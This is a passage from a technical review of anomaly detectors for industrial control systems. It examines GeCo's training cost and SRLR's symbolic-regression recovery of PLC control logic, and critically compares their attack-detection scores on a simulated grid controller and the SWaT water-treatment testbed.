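The terms in brackets count the sets of zero, one, two and three inputs. With SWaT's 48 signals, they add up to 1 + 48 + 1,128 + 17,296 = 18,473 sets, which makes about 1.77 million equations. WADI has about two and a half times as many signals (122) but needs about 42 times as many equations (73.9 million). Each fit also takes nearly twice as long on WADI because the training recording is longer.

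Training time therefore depends heavily on the limit on inputs. Allowing only two would cut SWaT's training to about an hour, and allowing four would extend it to about a week if each fit took the same time. Two inputs were enough for the tank balance, but Wolsing and colleagues recommend three where the computation is feasible.

Once trained, GeCo checks a full set of SWaT readings in 0.2 milliseconds, and an operator can change S and G without repeating the search. On BATADAL, training on a tenth of the data cut training time by about 84% and lowered F1 by only 0.002, although eTaF1 fell by 0.048.

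An engineer could shorten the search by listing plausible inputs for each signal. With 30 candidates per signal instead of 122, WADI's training time would fall from 46.9 days to about 17 hours. However, the list might leave out a dependency that the engineer didn't know about.

Better software might save even more time without narrowing the search. Wolsing and colleagues run a general-purpose fitting routine for every candidate equation, and on SWaT each run processes about 400,000 samples. For the additive template, least squares needs only the sum of each signal and the sum of the products of each pair of signals. A program could calculate these sums once and reuse them for every combination of inputs.

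## SRLR: recovering a grid frequency controller's formula

GeCo picks the inputs of each equation, but the equation must follow one of two templates. SRLR (symbolic regression based logic recovery) also searches for the equation's form. Zhou and colleagues designed it to work out a PLC's control logic from the readings the PLC receives and the commands it sends. SRLR then predicts each command and raises an alarm when the PLC sends a different one.

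A security firm often can't read the PLC's program, though that would be an easier way to find out what the PLC should do. Zhou and colleagues worked with several state-owned operators whose rules classify the code as confidential, even from the security firms they hire. Equipment vendors own some of the code and don't share it even with the operators. These operators usually let a security firm record the PLC's inputs and outputs, and often provide a test system that runs the same program.

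SRLR is designed to detect attacks that change how the PLC responds to correct sensor readings. An attacker might take over the workstation engineers use to program the PLC, or tamper with the firmware, the software that runs underneath the control program. A firmware attack can leave the control program unchanged, so inspecting the program would not reveal the attack, but the wrong commands still appear in the PLC's output. Zhou and colleagues assume throughout that the sensor readings are true.

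### Searching for a formula with a neural network

Symbolic regression searches for a formula's structure and constants together, whereas ordinary regression fits only the constants of a formula that someone has already chosen. The number of possible structures grows exponentially with the formula's length, so a program can't try them all the way GeCo tries all its templates.

SRLR's search builds on a method from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, call DSR. A recurrent neural network produces formulas one symbol at a time, starting with the outermost operation. For the formula c₁·x(t) + c₂·x(t−1), the sequence is

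+, ×, c₁, x(t), ×, c₂, x(t−1)

The plus sign needs two arguments, so the symbols after it supply the first argument and then the second. The formula is complete when no argument is missing. At each step, the network gives every available symbol a probability, and the program randomly draws one according to these probabilities. The program rules out pointless choices, such as the logarithm of an exponential, by setting their probability to zero.

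The constants are only placeholders at first. Once the network has produced a batch of formulas, an optimiser finds the best constants for each one, and the program calculates a reward from the fit:

reward = 1 / (1 + NRMSE)

NRMSE is the typical prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the recorded output. A perfect formula gets a reward of 1, and a formula whose typical error is half a standard deviation gets 1/1.5 = 0.67. Zhou and colleagues leave out the "1 +", which keeps the formulas in the same order but removes the upper limit on the reward.

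The network then trains on only the formulas with the highest rewards. If a batch contains 1,000 formulas and the user keeps the top 5%, the program discards 950 and makes the symbol choices behind the other 50 more probable, in proportion to how far each reward exceeds the cut-off. Standard reinforcement learning would use all 1,000 to raise the average reward. The search needs only one good formula, so Petersen and colleagues accept many bad ones to improve the best. On twelve benchmark formulas, this version found the exact expression in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for the standard version.

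In 100 attempts, DSR never recovered x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y, which looks no harder than the formula of a real controller. It also may not be the best search method available. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 symbolic regression methods, including DSR's successor uDSR, and found that none was best on every dataset. Several of the top scorers used genetic programming, an older approach that mutates and recombines formulas. SRLR's results therefore depend heavily on what Zhou and colleagues added to DSR for industrial controllers.

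### Replacing integrals with s

A PID command depends on the sum of all past errors. Written out in terms of individual readings, that sum would take thousands of terms. Engineers avoid the problem by working in the s-domain, where multiplying a signal by s means taking its rate of change and dividing it by s means adding it up over time. The PID controller then becomes

H(s) = K_P + K_I/s + K_D·s

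The controller's transfer function, H(s), describes how the controller turns the error into a command. It can be written as a ratio of two polynomials in s and is short enough for DSR to find.

For this kind of search, SRLR builds candidate controllers from +, −, ×, ÷, constants and s. It then runs each candidate on the recorded inputs in small time steps and compares the simulated commands with the recorded ones. For example, if the candidate is 0.6/s and the error is constant at 0.05, the command rises by 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.003 in each 0.1-second step.

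Zhou and colleagues tested SRLR on a simpler frequency control simulation with a single PID controller, whose transfer function was (1050s² + 5030s + 3000)/(s² + 100s). This corresponds to gains of K_P = 50, K_I = 30 and K_D = 10, with a filter that smooths the derivative term. They measured the result with the best fit ratio, which divides the model's error by the recorded signal's variation around its average and subtracts that from 1, so a perfect fit scores 1.

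SRLR's formula had gains of 49.9, 29.9 and 10.0 and a best fit ratio of 0.9997. MATLAB's transfer function tool, which also works in the s-domain, got the first two gains right but gave a K_D of 4.3 and a best fit ratio of 0.59. PySR and Operon, two widely used symbolic regression programs that ran without the s-domain step, did poorly on the PID controller.

The s-domain doesn't suit every controller. A PLC that only switches a pump on and off is easier to describe with current readings, so the user has to decide which kind of formula to search for. Zhou and colleagues say the choice takes only slight knowledge of the system.

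### One formula for each operating mode

Many controllers follow different formulas at different times. The recording doesn't show which formula was active at each moment, so SRLR has to identify which samples came from the same formula before it can fit that formula properly.

SRLR alternates between the two problems. It first fits a formula to a short stretch at the start of the recording. It then assigns every sample the formula predicts with an error below 0.001 to the same mode as that stretch, refits the formula to the enlarged set, and repeats. When the set is complete, SRLR removes those samples and starts again with the rest, until none are left. The number of modes therefore doesn't have to be set in advance.

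SRLR gives the starting stretch a much looser error limit of 1, because a tighter limit would discard samples needed to improve the first rough formula. This works only if a mode lasts for at least a minimum number of samples after each switch, which Zhou and colleagues consider true of most industrial controllers. For noisy recordings, SRLR also assigns a whole block of 50 samples to a mode if more than 80% of the block belongs to that mode.

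Cluster DSR uses the same neural search but ignores the samples' order in time when grouping them. The two methods differed most on systems with complicated formulas. In one test with three modes and 2% noise, the second mode followed y = 6x₁/(6 + x₂). SRLR found y = 5.92x₁/(5.92 + x₂), which is almost identical. Cluster DSR found y = 0.477x₁² + 0.477x₁x₂, which has the wrong structure. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to samples assigned to the wrong mode.

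Once SRLR has identified the modes, it looks for the condition that triggers a switch. It collects the samples around each mode change, discards outliers, and runs another formula search to find the boundary between the modes.

### Outliers and needlessly long formulas

A few bad readings can mislead the search, because a long enough formula can fit them. One of SRLR's two defences is to drop a fixed percentage of samples, those with the largest errors, before fitting each candidate formula's constants and calculating its reward. Early candidates usually fit the ordinary data first, so bad readings have larger errors. Rare but genuine behaviour may also produce large errors and be dropped.

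The other defence is a penalty on complexity. Each plus, minus, multiplication sign, constant or variable adds 1 to a formula's complexity, a division adds 2, a sine or cosine 3, and a logarithm or exponential 4. The penalty modifies the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for balancing fit against size:

penalty = (2m − ln L)/n + m

Here m is the complexity, n is the number of samples, and L measures how probable the recorded data would be if the formula were true. In the standard part of the score, m hardly matters when n is large. With 180,000 samples and a complexity of 20, for example, 2m/n is only 0.0002. Zhou and colleagues therefore added the extra m at the end. Under this penalty alone, adding one more symbol improves the score only if it cuts the typical error by a factor of about 2.7.

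The penalty also helps in the s-domain. For a turbine governor whose true formula was 1/(0.2s + 1), or 5/(s + 5), SRLR without the penalty returned (5.001s − 0.000013)/(s² + 5.001s). Dividing the top and bottom by s gives nearly the true formula, but few engineers would quickly see that. With the penalty, SRLR returned 5.001/(s + 5.001). Both formulas had a best fit ratio of 0.9999.

To test both defences together, Zhou and colleagues used a smoothing filter of a kind that PLCs often apply to noisy sensors. Each output is 80% of the new reading plus 20% of the previous output. Cut off after three readings, this gives

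y = 0.8x(t) + 0.16x(t−1) + 0.032x(t−2)

They applied the filter to real SWaT readings and then corrupted 1% of the data. SRLR recovered the following formulas:

| Drops outliers | Penalises complexity | Recovered formula | Complexity | Best fit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A long expression that divides by x(t−2) | 29 | 0.8293 |
| No | Yes | 0.992x(t) − 0.228x(t−1) + 0.228x(t−2) | 10 | 0.9897 |
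| Yes | No | 0.800x(t) + 0.2x(t−1)·[0.96 + 0.0005x(t−2) − 0.0005x(t−1)] − 0.0007 | 24 | 0.9959 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.799x(t) + 0.163x(t−1) + 0.031x(t−2) | 15 | 0.9945 |

Only the version that both dropped outliers and penalised complexity recovered the true formula. Dropping outliers improved the fit most, and the complexity penalty removed terms that did not belong. On clean data, the penalty alone was enough to recover the formula.

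The fit barely distinguishes the right formula from the wrong ones. The third row's formula even fits slightly better than the fourth's. It effectively replaces the two older readings with one, whose weight of 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.192 equals their combined weight of 0.16 + 0.032. The second row's weights also add up to 0.992, as the true filter's do. SWaT's readings change so little from one second to the next that any formula with the right total fits well. A high best fit ratio is therefore weak evidence that a formula is right, and someone recovering an unknown controller would have no true formula to compare it with.

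NARMAX, a simpler and long-established regression method, failed on the corrupted data by itself, but it also came close to the true formula after a filter had replaced readings far from their local median. It found y(t) = 0.812x(t) + 0.181y(t−1), where the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Its best fit ratio was 0.9970, above SRLR's 0.9945. SRLR did better when more of the data was corrupted. At 6% corruption, NARMAX's weights were 0.912 and 0.080, while SRLR's were still 0.800, 0.159 and 0.033.

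### A controller that switches between two formulas

For the attack tests, Zhou and colleagues gave their simulated British grid a controller with two modes. When the error is below 0.1, the controller uses all three PID terms. Above 0.1, it drops the integral term and becomes a PD controller.

The switch turns off the integral term during large errors to prevent a problem called windup. Without it, suppose K_I is 0.6 and a large disturbance holds the error at 0.5 for 20 seconds. The integral term would reach 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6, while the proportional term is only about 1. By then the generators may be running at their limit, so the extra command has no effect. When the error returns to zero, the integral term is still 6, and the frequency overshoots until an error in the other direction cancels it.

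SRLR trained for 5.7 hours and recovered these transfer functions:

| Mode | True formula | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| PD, error above 0.1 | (3.3s + 2.1) / (s + 1) | (3.874s + 2.599) / (1.182s + 1.231) |
| PID, error below 0.1 | (3.3s² + 2.7s + 0.6) / (s² + s) | (3.027s² + 2.099s + 0.4469) / (s² + 0.6936s) |

The recovered coefficients differ from the true ones, but multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number changes every coefficient without changing the controller, so comparing the controllers' behavior is more useful. When the error is constant, s can be set to zero. The true PD controller then has a gain of 2.1/1 = 2.1, so an error of 0.2 leads to a command of 0.42. The recovered controller has a gain of 2.599/1.231 = 2.11.

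Setting s to zero in the PID formula makes the denominator zero, because the integral term keeps growing for as long as the error lasts. Multiplying the formula by s before setting s to zero gives the rate of growth, which is 0.6/1 = 0.6 for the true controller and 0.4469/0.6936 = 0.64 for the recovered one.

The remaining settings follow from writing the controller as

K_P + K_I/s + K_D·s/(T·s + 1)

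where T is the time constant of the filter on the derivative term. Putting everything over a common denominator and matching the coefficients gives:

| Setting | True value | Recovered, PD mode | Recovered, PID mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional gain K_P | 2.1 | 2.11 | 2.10 |
| Integral gain K_I | 0.6 | none | 0.64 |
| Derivative gain K_D | 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Filter time constant T | 1 | 0.96 | 1.44 |

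SRLR estimated the threshold for switching between the modes as 0.0979, close to the true 0.1. It found the right structure for both formulas and an almost exact proportional gain. The derivative part of the PID mode was less accurate, and its filter was 44% too slow.

The error in the integral gain could matter more in practice. After a lasting change in demand, the controller brings the control error back to zero, and the whole command then comes from the integral term. The recovered formula would predict a command about 7% too high for as long as the change in demand lasts. The alarm threshold has to allow for this gap, so an attacker who changed the integral gain by only a few per cent could probably avoid detection.

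SRLR was less accurate on some other controllers. Zhou and colleagues also simulated a voltage regulator whose PID controller had a proportional gain of 1.6. SRLR's formula implies a gain of 1.31, which is 18% too low, although its best fit ratio was 0.989. Across 79 simulated regulators with different settings, the average ratio was 0.997, which shows that the formulas predicted well but does not show that they recovered the correct settings.

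### Three attacks on the controller

The test recording contains three kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker replaces some of the controller's commands with false ones at random moments. In the second, the attacker changes the controller's settings and leaves them changed. In the third, the attacker disables the controller for part of each period and then restores it, which makes the attack harder to notice.

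SRLR computes the command that the recovered formula prescribes and averages the absolute difference from the actual command. It then smooths this score over time, because the prediction can be briefly wrong when the controller changes mode. The point-wise F1 scores, with their standard deviations, were:

| Detector | False commands | Altered settings | Intermittent disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRLR | 0.998 ± 0.001 | 0.996 ± 0.008 | 0.982 ± 0.026 |
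| CascadedNN | 0.992 ± 0.013 | 0.974 ± 0.057 | 0.973 ± 0.039 |
| RNN | 0.980 ± 0.032 | 0.929 ± 0.084 | 0.886 ± 0.082 |
| NSIBF | 0.873 ± 0.093 | 0.751 ± 0.062 | 0.584 ± 0.021 |
| USAD | 0.852 ± 0.180 | 0.756 ± 0.127 | 0.506 ± 0.073 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.812 ± 0.101 | 0.706 ± 0.089 | 0.723 ± 0.102 |
| EncDec-AD | 0.336 ± 0.103 | 0.772 ± 0.140 | 0.503 ± 0.080 |
| DAGMM | 0.273 ± 0.133 | 0.701 ± 0.092 | 0.482 ± 0.079 |

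CascadedNN and RNN are neural networks that predict the controller's output. SRLR beat CascadedNN in all three tests, but by only 0.006, 0.022 and 0.010. Each gap is smaller than CascadedNN's standard deviation. SRLR's scores also varied less, so the evidence is better for its consistency than for its higher average.

Several of the other networks did hardly better than a constant alarm. DAGMM's recall was at least 0.995 in every test, with a precision of 0.16, 0.55 and 0.32, so it must have flagged nearly the whole recording, and its scores are roughly what a constant alarm would get. On altered settings, the four detectors just above DAGMM in the table had F1 scores at most 0.07 higher, so an F1 of 0.77 on this test means very little.

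With point adjustment, the leading detectors score almost the same. On altered-settings attacks, which last a long time, SRLR, CascadedNN and RNN all scored 0.9999, and EncDec-AD rose from 0.772 to 0.996. SRLR and CascadedNN tied again at 0.9999 on intermittent disabling, and scored 0.998 and 0.994 on false commands.

The altered settings were also fairly easy to detect. The random changes to the three gains were typically about as large as the gains themselves, so most changed the commands substantially. The results give little idea of how SRLR would handle an attacker who adjusted the controller slightly and waited for the effects to build up.

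### What the formula contributes

Zhou and colleagues attribute SRLR's lead to its accurate recovery of the two formulas and the switch between them. CascadedNN did nearly as well without recovering any formula, so readability can't be the main reason for the high scores. Both detectors predict the controller's output and check it against the command actually sent.

CascadedNN and RNN come from *Deep Learning and System Identification*, in which Ljung, Andersson and colleagues connect deep learning with the methods control engineers have long used to model systems from data. In a cascaded network, each layer receives the original inputs and the results of all earlier layers. Ljung and colleagues show that such a network is a nonlinear version of a standard engineering model that predicts a system's next output from its recent inputs and outputs.

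They also point out that a network built from rectified linear units, a common type, computes a function made of straight pieces. Zhou and colleagues used these units in the CascadedNN of their recovery experiments. The simulated grid controller follows one linear law when the error is small and another when it is large, so a black box built from these units could learn it very well.

An autoencoder such as USAD checks whether the readings as a whole resemble normal operation. If an attacker halves the proportional gain, an error of 0.05 adds about 0.05 to the command instead of 0.105. That error and that addition are each common in normal operation, and a network that reconstructs a wide range of readings may reconstruct this pair fairly accurately. A detector that predicts the command from the error would detect that the addition is half as large as it should be.

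Prediction alone doesn't guarantee a good score, however. NSIBF also models how inputs lead to outputs, but it reached only 0.584 on intermittent disabling, possibly because its Bayesian filter adjusts to the wrong commands. Zhou and colleagues did not test that explanation. Settling the matter would require comparing a readable formula and a black box that have equal prediction errors on normal data, using the same attacks, and they did not do this either.

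In the recovery experiments, CascadedNN and an LSTM were nearly as accurate as SRLR on two simple switching systems but fell behind on systems with more complicated formulas. Those formulas were short expressions with products and divisions, which SRLR can write exactly but a network can only approximate.

After an alarm, an engineer can also use the formula to work out what the command should have been, or compare the recovered gains with the settings on record. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a simulated light-following robot whose PLC program has three modes. If an attacker swaps a minus sign for a plus in one mode, only the rule for that mode fails, so engineers know which part of the program to inspect. For the grid controller, an alarm would show the mode and the size of the discrepancy, but not whether the attacker had altered the settings or replaced the command afterwards.

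### Conditions that favour SRLR

SRLR assumes that sensor measurements have not been falsified, so it does not cover false data injection. When an attacker falsifies a measurement, SRLR receives the same false value as the controller, predicts the same command and raises no alarm. Zhou and colleagues present SRLR as a complement to detectors that protect the measurements. Those detectors must handle false data injection on the grid separately.

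The simulated controller also has a short formula by design, and the simulation runs it exactly. This is the best possible case for a method that searches for short formulas. A real controller may contain special cases added years ago or use signals that the operator doesn't record.

As in many of the SWaT comparisons, each F1 score here uses the threshold that worked best on the test recording. SRLR includes a way to set the threshold without attack labels, but the published scores don't measure how well it works. Setting a threshold from normal data may be easier here than on SWaT, because a simulated grid doesn't age or drift between the normal and test recordings.

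Once trained, SRLR takes little time or space to run. In a test with OpenPLC, free software that turns a computer into a PLC, each check added 1.9 milliseconds, and the rules and code took up about 2 megabytes. SRLR is slower to train than older methods on the systems those methods can handle. On a system that switches between three linear formulas, it needed about an hour, while a method designed for such systems took one second and fitted the clean data about as well.

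### Controllers without a short formula

Some controllers don't follow the kind of formula SRLR looks for. In model predictive control, the controller simulates the next few seconds or minutes, compares possible sequences of commands, and picks the best one that stays within the equipment's limits. It repeats this optimisation at every step, so its behaviour rarely reduces to a short expression. Zhou and colleagues exclude model predictive control, H-infinity control (a method for designing controllers that tolerate errors in the plant model), and programs that have dozens of branches or respond to interrupts.

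Timers and counters are a borderline case. A timer that switches on a pump after a button is held for three seconds can be written as a formula that adds up the time and compares it with three seconds. Zhou and colleagues argue that SRLR could recover such formulas because they resemble the smoothing filter. That is plausible, but recovering a filter with three fixed weights is much easier than recovering a program with several interacting timers.

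For such programs, Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, instead give a large language model a summary of the PLC's recorded inputs and outputs and have it write a complete program in Structured Text, a standard PLC language that includes timers and counters. Their software runs the program on the recorded inputs, finds where its outputs differ from the recording, and returns those parts to the model for correction. It checks the program at most three times.

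Of 47 test programs, 43 reproduced their recordings exactly. On new random inputs, an average of 94% of time steps were fully correct. A classical method that learns state diagrams matched 97% of the original recordings but only 40% of the new ones. It does not model elapsed time, so it represents a three-second timer as 30 separate states.

Most of the remaining errors were in parts of the programs that the recordings had never exercised, such as a counter that never reached its limit. Chang and Khan therefore took 31 imperfect programs and added one recording designed to trigger rare behaviour. Agreement on another set of unusual inputs rose from 80% to 98%.

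They also tried the method on HAI, a testbed with a boiler and simulated power generation, where it recovered the rules for a water pump and a valve. The pump rule detected the only attack on those devices, in which the attacker ran the pump when it should have been off. It also raised 12 false alarms in 64 hours, while a simple check on the signal's normal range raised 489. All 12 occurred when the plant's load was within a megawatt of a switching point in the rule, probably because the real controller uses a filtered or unrecorded signal there. One attack is too few to estimate a detection rate, but the test shows that a recovered program can predict the behavior of real equipment, not only of a simulation.

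SRLR depends on its training recording in the same way. If the error on the simulated grid had never exceeded 0.1 during training, SRLR could not have discovered the PD mode, and the first large disturbance afterwards might have set off a false alarm. An operator can't safely cause such disturbances on a working grid, but could record them more safely on the test systems that run the same PLC program.

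## SRLR against deep detectors on the water treatment data

A grid frequency controller sends a command that varies continuously, but most commands in a water plant just open a valve or start a pump. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed SRLR's search for SWaT. They worked in the time domain and put every candidate formula inside a step function, which turns any number into an on or off command:

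command = step(f), where step(f) = 1 if f ≥ 0 and 0 if f < 0

The search then only has to find f, which can use current sensor readings and readings from a fixed time earlier. For a pump that should run whenever a tank's level is above 800 millimetres, f could be level − 800, 2 × level − 1,600, or any other formula that changes sign at 800. This makes a working formula easier to find, but the one in the PLC is harder to identify from the data because very different formulas can give the same commands.

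Zhou and colleagues divided the 51 signals into six groups, one for each physical process, and searched within each group for relationships that held throughout the training data. After about 4.1 hours they had 15 rules. An engineer could read all 15 in a few minutes, but if each rule predicts one device, the rules cover at most 15 of the plant's 26 actuators.

Searching each group separately also prevents the formulas from capturing some of the plant's real control logic. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, the stage 1 PLC starts pump P101 when the stage 3 tank falls to its low mark and stops it at the high mark. If the groups follow the plant's stages, a formula for P101 cannot use that tank's level meter, LIT301. It could still predict the pump's state from the flow the pump produces, but that flow is a result of the command, not its cause.

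### Three published rules

Zhou and colleagues printed three of their rules as examples. The first predicts P205, the pump that doses sodium hypochlorite (bleach). Besides the water's pH (AIT202) and flow (FIT201), it uses the oxidation-reduction potential, or ORP (AIT203), a voltage that rises as hypochlorite is added. With F for the flow, and a prime mark for an earlier reading, the formula is

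f = pH³·F − ORP·F′ + ORP − 2·ORP′

Suppose the pH is 8.4, the flow is 2.5 cubic metres an hour and the ORP is 400 millivolts, all steady. Then f = 1,482 − 1,000 + 400 − 800 = 82, so the pump should be on. At a steady 430 millivolts, f is −23, so the pump should be off. In one recorded attack, the attacker switched P205 off when the formula predicted it should be on, and the mismatch raised an alarm.

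The second rule predicts MV302, the valve that lets filtered water leave the ultrafiltration membranes. As printed, it is

MV302 = step(DPIT301 − 0.0115·LIT301) × (FIT301 + LIT301 + FIT301′)

where DPIT301 is the pressure difference across the membranes and FIT301 is the flow through them. This can't be right, because the result isn't an on or off command. With a pressure difference of 20, a tank level of 900 and a flow of 2.2, the step function gives 1 and the bracket gives 904.4, so the rule predicts a valve state of 904.4. It would raise an alarm whenever the valve was open.

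The most likely explanation is a misplaced bracket, with the whole product meant to be inside the step function. The rule would then reduce to "MV302 is open when DPIT301 is at least 0.0115 × LIT301", because the other factor, the sum of a level and two flows, is always positive and can't change the product's sign. For tank levels between 780 and 1,020 millimetres, the threshold would be between 9.0 and 11.7. However, the extra factor's six symbols would have no effect, and SRLR's complexity penalty is supposed to remove such symbols.

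The third rule raises an alarm if LIT301 goes below 780 or above 1,020 millimetres, and it uses no symbolic regression. Zhou and colleagues give these limits as the range in the training data. They must have left out the start-up period when they chose them, because Goh and colleagues began with an empty tank that took about six hours to fill, even though the training set is only about half an hour shorter than the recording that precedes the test data.

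### Which attacks the rules can detect

Each example belongs to one of three classes into which Zhou and colleagues sorted SWaT's 36 attacks:

| Attack class | Attacks | Published example | Check used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker changes an actuator's value | 19 | P205 switched off | Recovered formula |
| The attacker falsifies a sensor that has a stable relationship with an actuator | 6 | False DPIT301 reading | Recovered formula |
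| The attacker falsifies a sensor with no such relationship | 11 | False LIT301 reading | Range check |

The formulas SRLR recovers can therefore detect at most 25 of the 36 attacks. Zhou and colleagues say that SRLR can't detect the other 11, and that range checks catch those only when the false value is outside the normal range.

SRLR was built for the first class, in which an actuator ends up in a state that the sensor readings don't justify. SRLR detects this mismatch using the formula for that actuator.

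The second class breaks SRLR's assumption that sensor readings are true, yet SRLR detected the DPIT301 attack, which is an example of this class. While the attacker falsified the pressure reading, valve MV302 opened and closed repeatedly, but the formula predicted that it should stay open. Because DPIT301 controls the flushing of the membranes, the PLC was probably following its program, starting one flush after another in response to the false reading. An exact copy of that program would have predicted the same valve movements and raised no alarm. SRLR detected the attack because its formula describes how the pressure and the valve normally go together, which is closer to an invariant than to recovered control logic.

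For the third class, Zhou and colleagues found that tampering with LIT301 did not affect the prediction for MV302, although LIT301 appears in that formula. But LIT301 also starts and stops pump P101, and *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes blocking any command to open valve MV201 while LIT301 is above its high mark. Both actuators are outside stage 3, so some of the 11 attacks might move into the second class if the search could combine signals from different stages.

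The range check on LIT301 detects an attack that raises the reading to 1,100 millimetres, but it is much weaker against gradual changes. *DAICS* (2020) describes a SWaT attack that lowered a level reading by 0.5 millimetres a second for seven minutes, a total of 210 millimetres. If a false LIT301 reading started at 1,000 millimetres and fell in the same way, it would end at 790, still inside the permitted range. A check on the tank's water balance could detect this attack while it was happening.

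### The scores

Zhou and colleagues compared SRLR with the same detectors they used in the grid comparison. Two of the entries below are simplified versions of NSIBF that leave out its Bayesian filter and use the network's errors directly. NSIBF-RECON uses the reconstruction error, and NSIBF-PRED uses the prediction error.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Point-wise F1 | Point-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
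| SRLR | 0.982 | 0.723 | 0.833 | 0.930 |
| NSIBF-RECON | 0.967 | 0.627 | 0.760 | 0.869 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.996 | 0.607 | 0.754 | 0.799 |
| NSIBF-PRED | 0.947 | 0.611 | 0.742 | 0.868 |
| NSIBF | 0.773 | 0.637 | 0.698 | 0.869 |
| RNN | 0.939 | 0.561 | 0.696 | 0.905 |
| EncDec-AD | 0.827 | 0.608 | 0.694 | 0.876 |
| CascadedNN | 0.747 | 0.643 | 0.683 | 0.901 |
| USAD | 0.824 | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.853 |
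| DAGMM | 0.121 | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.853 |

SRLR leads NSIBF-RECON by 0.073 on point-wise F1. The standard deviations across repeated runs were 0.001 for SRLR and 0.004 for NSIBF-RECON, so this gap is too large to be noise, though SRLR's small lead on the grid data could have been. DAGMM got its best result by flagging every time point as an anomaly.

SRLR outperforms NSIBF-RECON and OmniAnomaly because its recall is higher; all three have a precision above 0.96. The test recording contains about 54,600 seconds of attack. SRLR flagged roughly 39,500 of them and NSIBF-RECON 34,200, a difference of about an hour and a half. SRLR still missed 28% of the attack time, more than four hours.

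A single ten-hour attack makes up nearly two-thirds of the attack time in SWaT. Apart from DAGMM, no network in the table had a recall above 0.65, so the others may have detected that attack and very little else. SRLR must have detected part of the other attacks too. If it flagged the whole ten-hour attack, it also flagged roughly a fifth of the remaining attack time, which is an improvement but leaves most of the shorter attacks' duration undetected.

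Zhou and colleagues did not publish a count of detected attacks, but the point-adjusted recall of 0.925 allows a rough estimate. The missing 7.5% must consist of attacks during which SRLR raised no alarm. They total about 4,100 seconds, or about nine attacks of the median length of 450 seconds. The true number could be quite different, because attack lengths vary and the point-wise results used a different threshold from the one that gave the best adjusted score.

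The point-adjusted scores are otherwise of little use here, because random anomaly scores have reached 0.969 on data from the same plant, higher than both SRLR's 0.930 and the RNN's 0.905.

### How strong the rivals were

The networks did worse in this comparison than in several others. USAD scored 0.681 on point-wise F1, whereas its inventors reported 0.792. Zhou and colleagues name GDN and TranAD among the leading deep detectors but did not run them on SWaT. Both have scored about 0.80 elsewhere, and similar scores here would cut SRLR's lead by more than half. In tests by Sarfraz and colleagues, principal component analysis scored 0.833, the same as SRLR, and GeCo scored 0.862. Small differences between separate studies mean little, but these results suggest that SRLR's score is typical of a good detector on this recording.

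The change in NSIBF's results is the most puzzling. In Feng and Tian's test, the Bayesian filter raised the point-adjusted F1 from 0.800, with the reconstruction error alone, to 0.919. In the new test, both versions scored 0.869, and the filter lowered point-wise precision from 0.967 to 0.773. Feng and Tian kept one sample every five seconds and gave the network a minute of readings at a time, and choices like these may explain part of the difference. If their F1 of 0.919 is used instead, SRLR's point-adjusted lead over NSIBF shrinks from 0.061 to 0.011.

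EncDec-AD scored 0.876 in the new test, up from 0.748 in Feng and Tian's, so the new test did not put every network at a disadvantage.

The bigger problem is that SRLR also used range checks, which Zhou and colleagues never scored separately. They attribute its high recall partly to readings outside valid ranges. In the GeCo comparison, SIMPLE, which uses only range limits and three other basic checks, had a recall of 0.867 and an F1 of 0.779. That F1 is higher than any network's in the table above. Some of SRLR's lead could therefore come from a test that an operator could quickly add to any of the networks. Measuring what the recovered formulas contribute would require scoring the range checks alone and then adding them to the networks.

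### Are the false alarms justified?

SRLR's precision implies about 12 minutes of false alarms in 110 hours of normal test time, or 0.19%. Zhou and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 0.68%, or about 45 minutes. The two figures probably come from different thresholds. Both are small, but an operator would also want to know how many separate alarms there were, since 12 minutes could be one long alarm or hundreds of short ones.

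Zhou and colleagues give three explanations for the false alarms and call some of the alarms justifiable. The strongest example is an alarm that stays on because the tank has not recovered, even though the "attack" label has ended. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes a slow recovery of this kind after an attack on LIT101 that was meant to empty the first tank. An operator would want an alarm to stay on while a tank is dangerously full or empty, so counting it as an error is unfair.

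Counting alarms during recovery periods as errors is equally unfair to every other detector. The networks' false alarms may also include recovery periods, but Zhou and colleagues examined only SRLR's false alarms. To their credit, they still counted these alarms as errors, so their argument did not inflate SRLR's precision.

Their second explanation is less convincing. In one case, SRLR raised an alarm as soon as a pump started, and Zhou and colleagues say this counted as false because the pipe had not yet burst. But the attack labels start when the attacker first acts, even if nothing is damaged yet, so if the attacker started the pump, that moment should already be labeled as an attack. Either the logged start time was slightly late, or the pump started for some other reason and the alarm was false.

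The third kind of false alarm occurs when a rule is correct but the data arrive late. SRLR found that the states of valve MV101 and flow meter FIT101 correspond, but in the test recording one reading sometimes updated later than the other, so for a few seconds they appeared to break the rule. Nothing was wrong with the plant, so such an alarm would not help an operator. Zhou and colleagues treat distinguishing these delays from attacks as a separate task from SRLR.

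Smoothing can remove many of them. Suppose the smoothed score moves a tenth of the way towards the latest error every second, and the error is 1 while the rule is broken. The score is 0.41 after five seconds and 0.52 after seven. With a threshold of 0.5, a seven-second delay would trigger the alarm but a five-second one would not. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would prevent alarms for delays of up to 11 seconds, but a real attack would trigger the alarm after 12 seconds instead of seven. Those extra five seconds matter little on a tank that takes minutes to fill.

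### Readable formulas and physical meaning

Anyone with a calculator can check the P205 formula against a set of readings. Working out why it should be true is harder. If the readings are steady, the formula can be rearranged so that the pump runs when

ORP ≤ pH³ × F / (F + 1)

Some of this makes sense. Without flow, the right side is zero, so the pump stays off and doesn't dose standing water. With flow, the pump stops once the ORP is high enough, as an engineer would expect of a hypochlorite pump. Goh and colleagues also list the flow meter FIT201 as a control for the dosing pumps.

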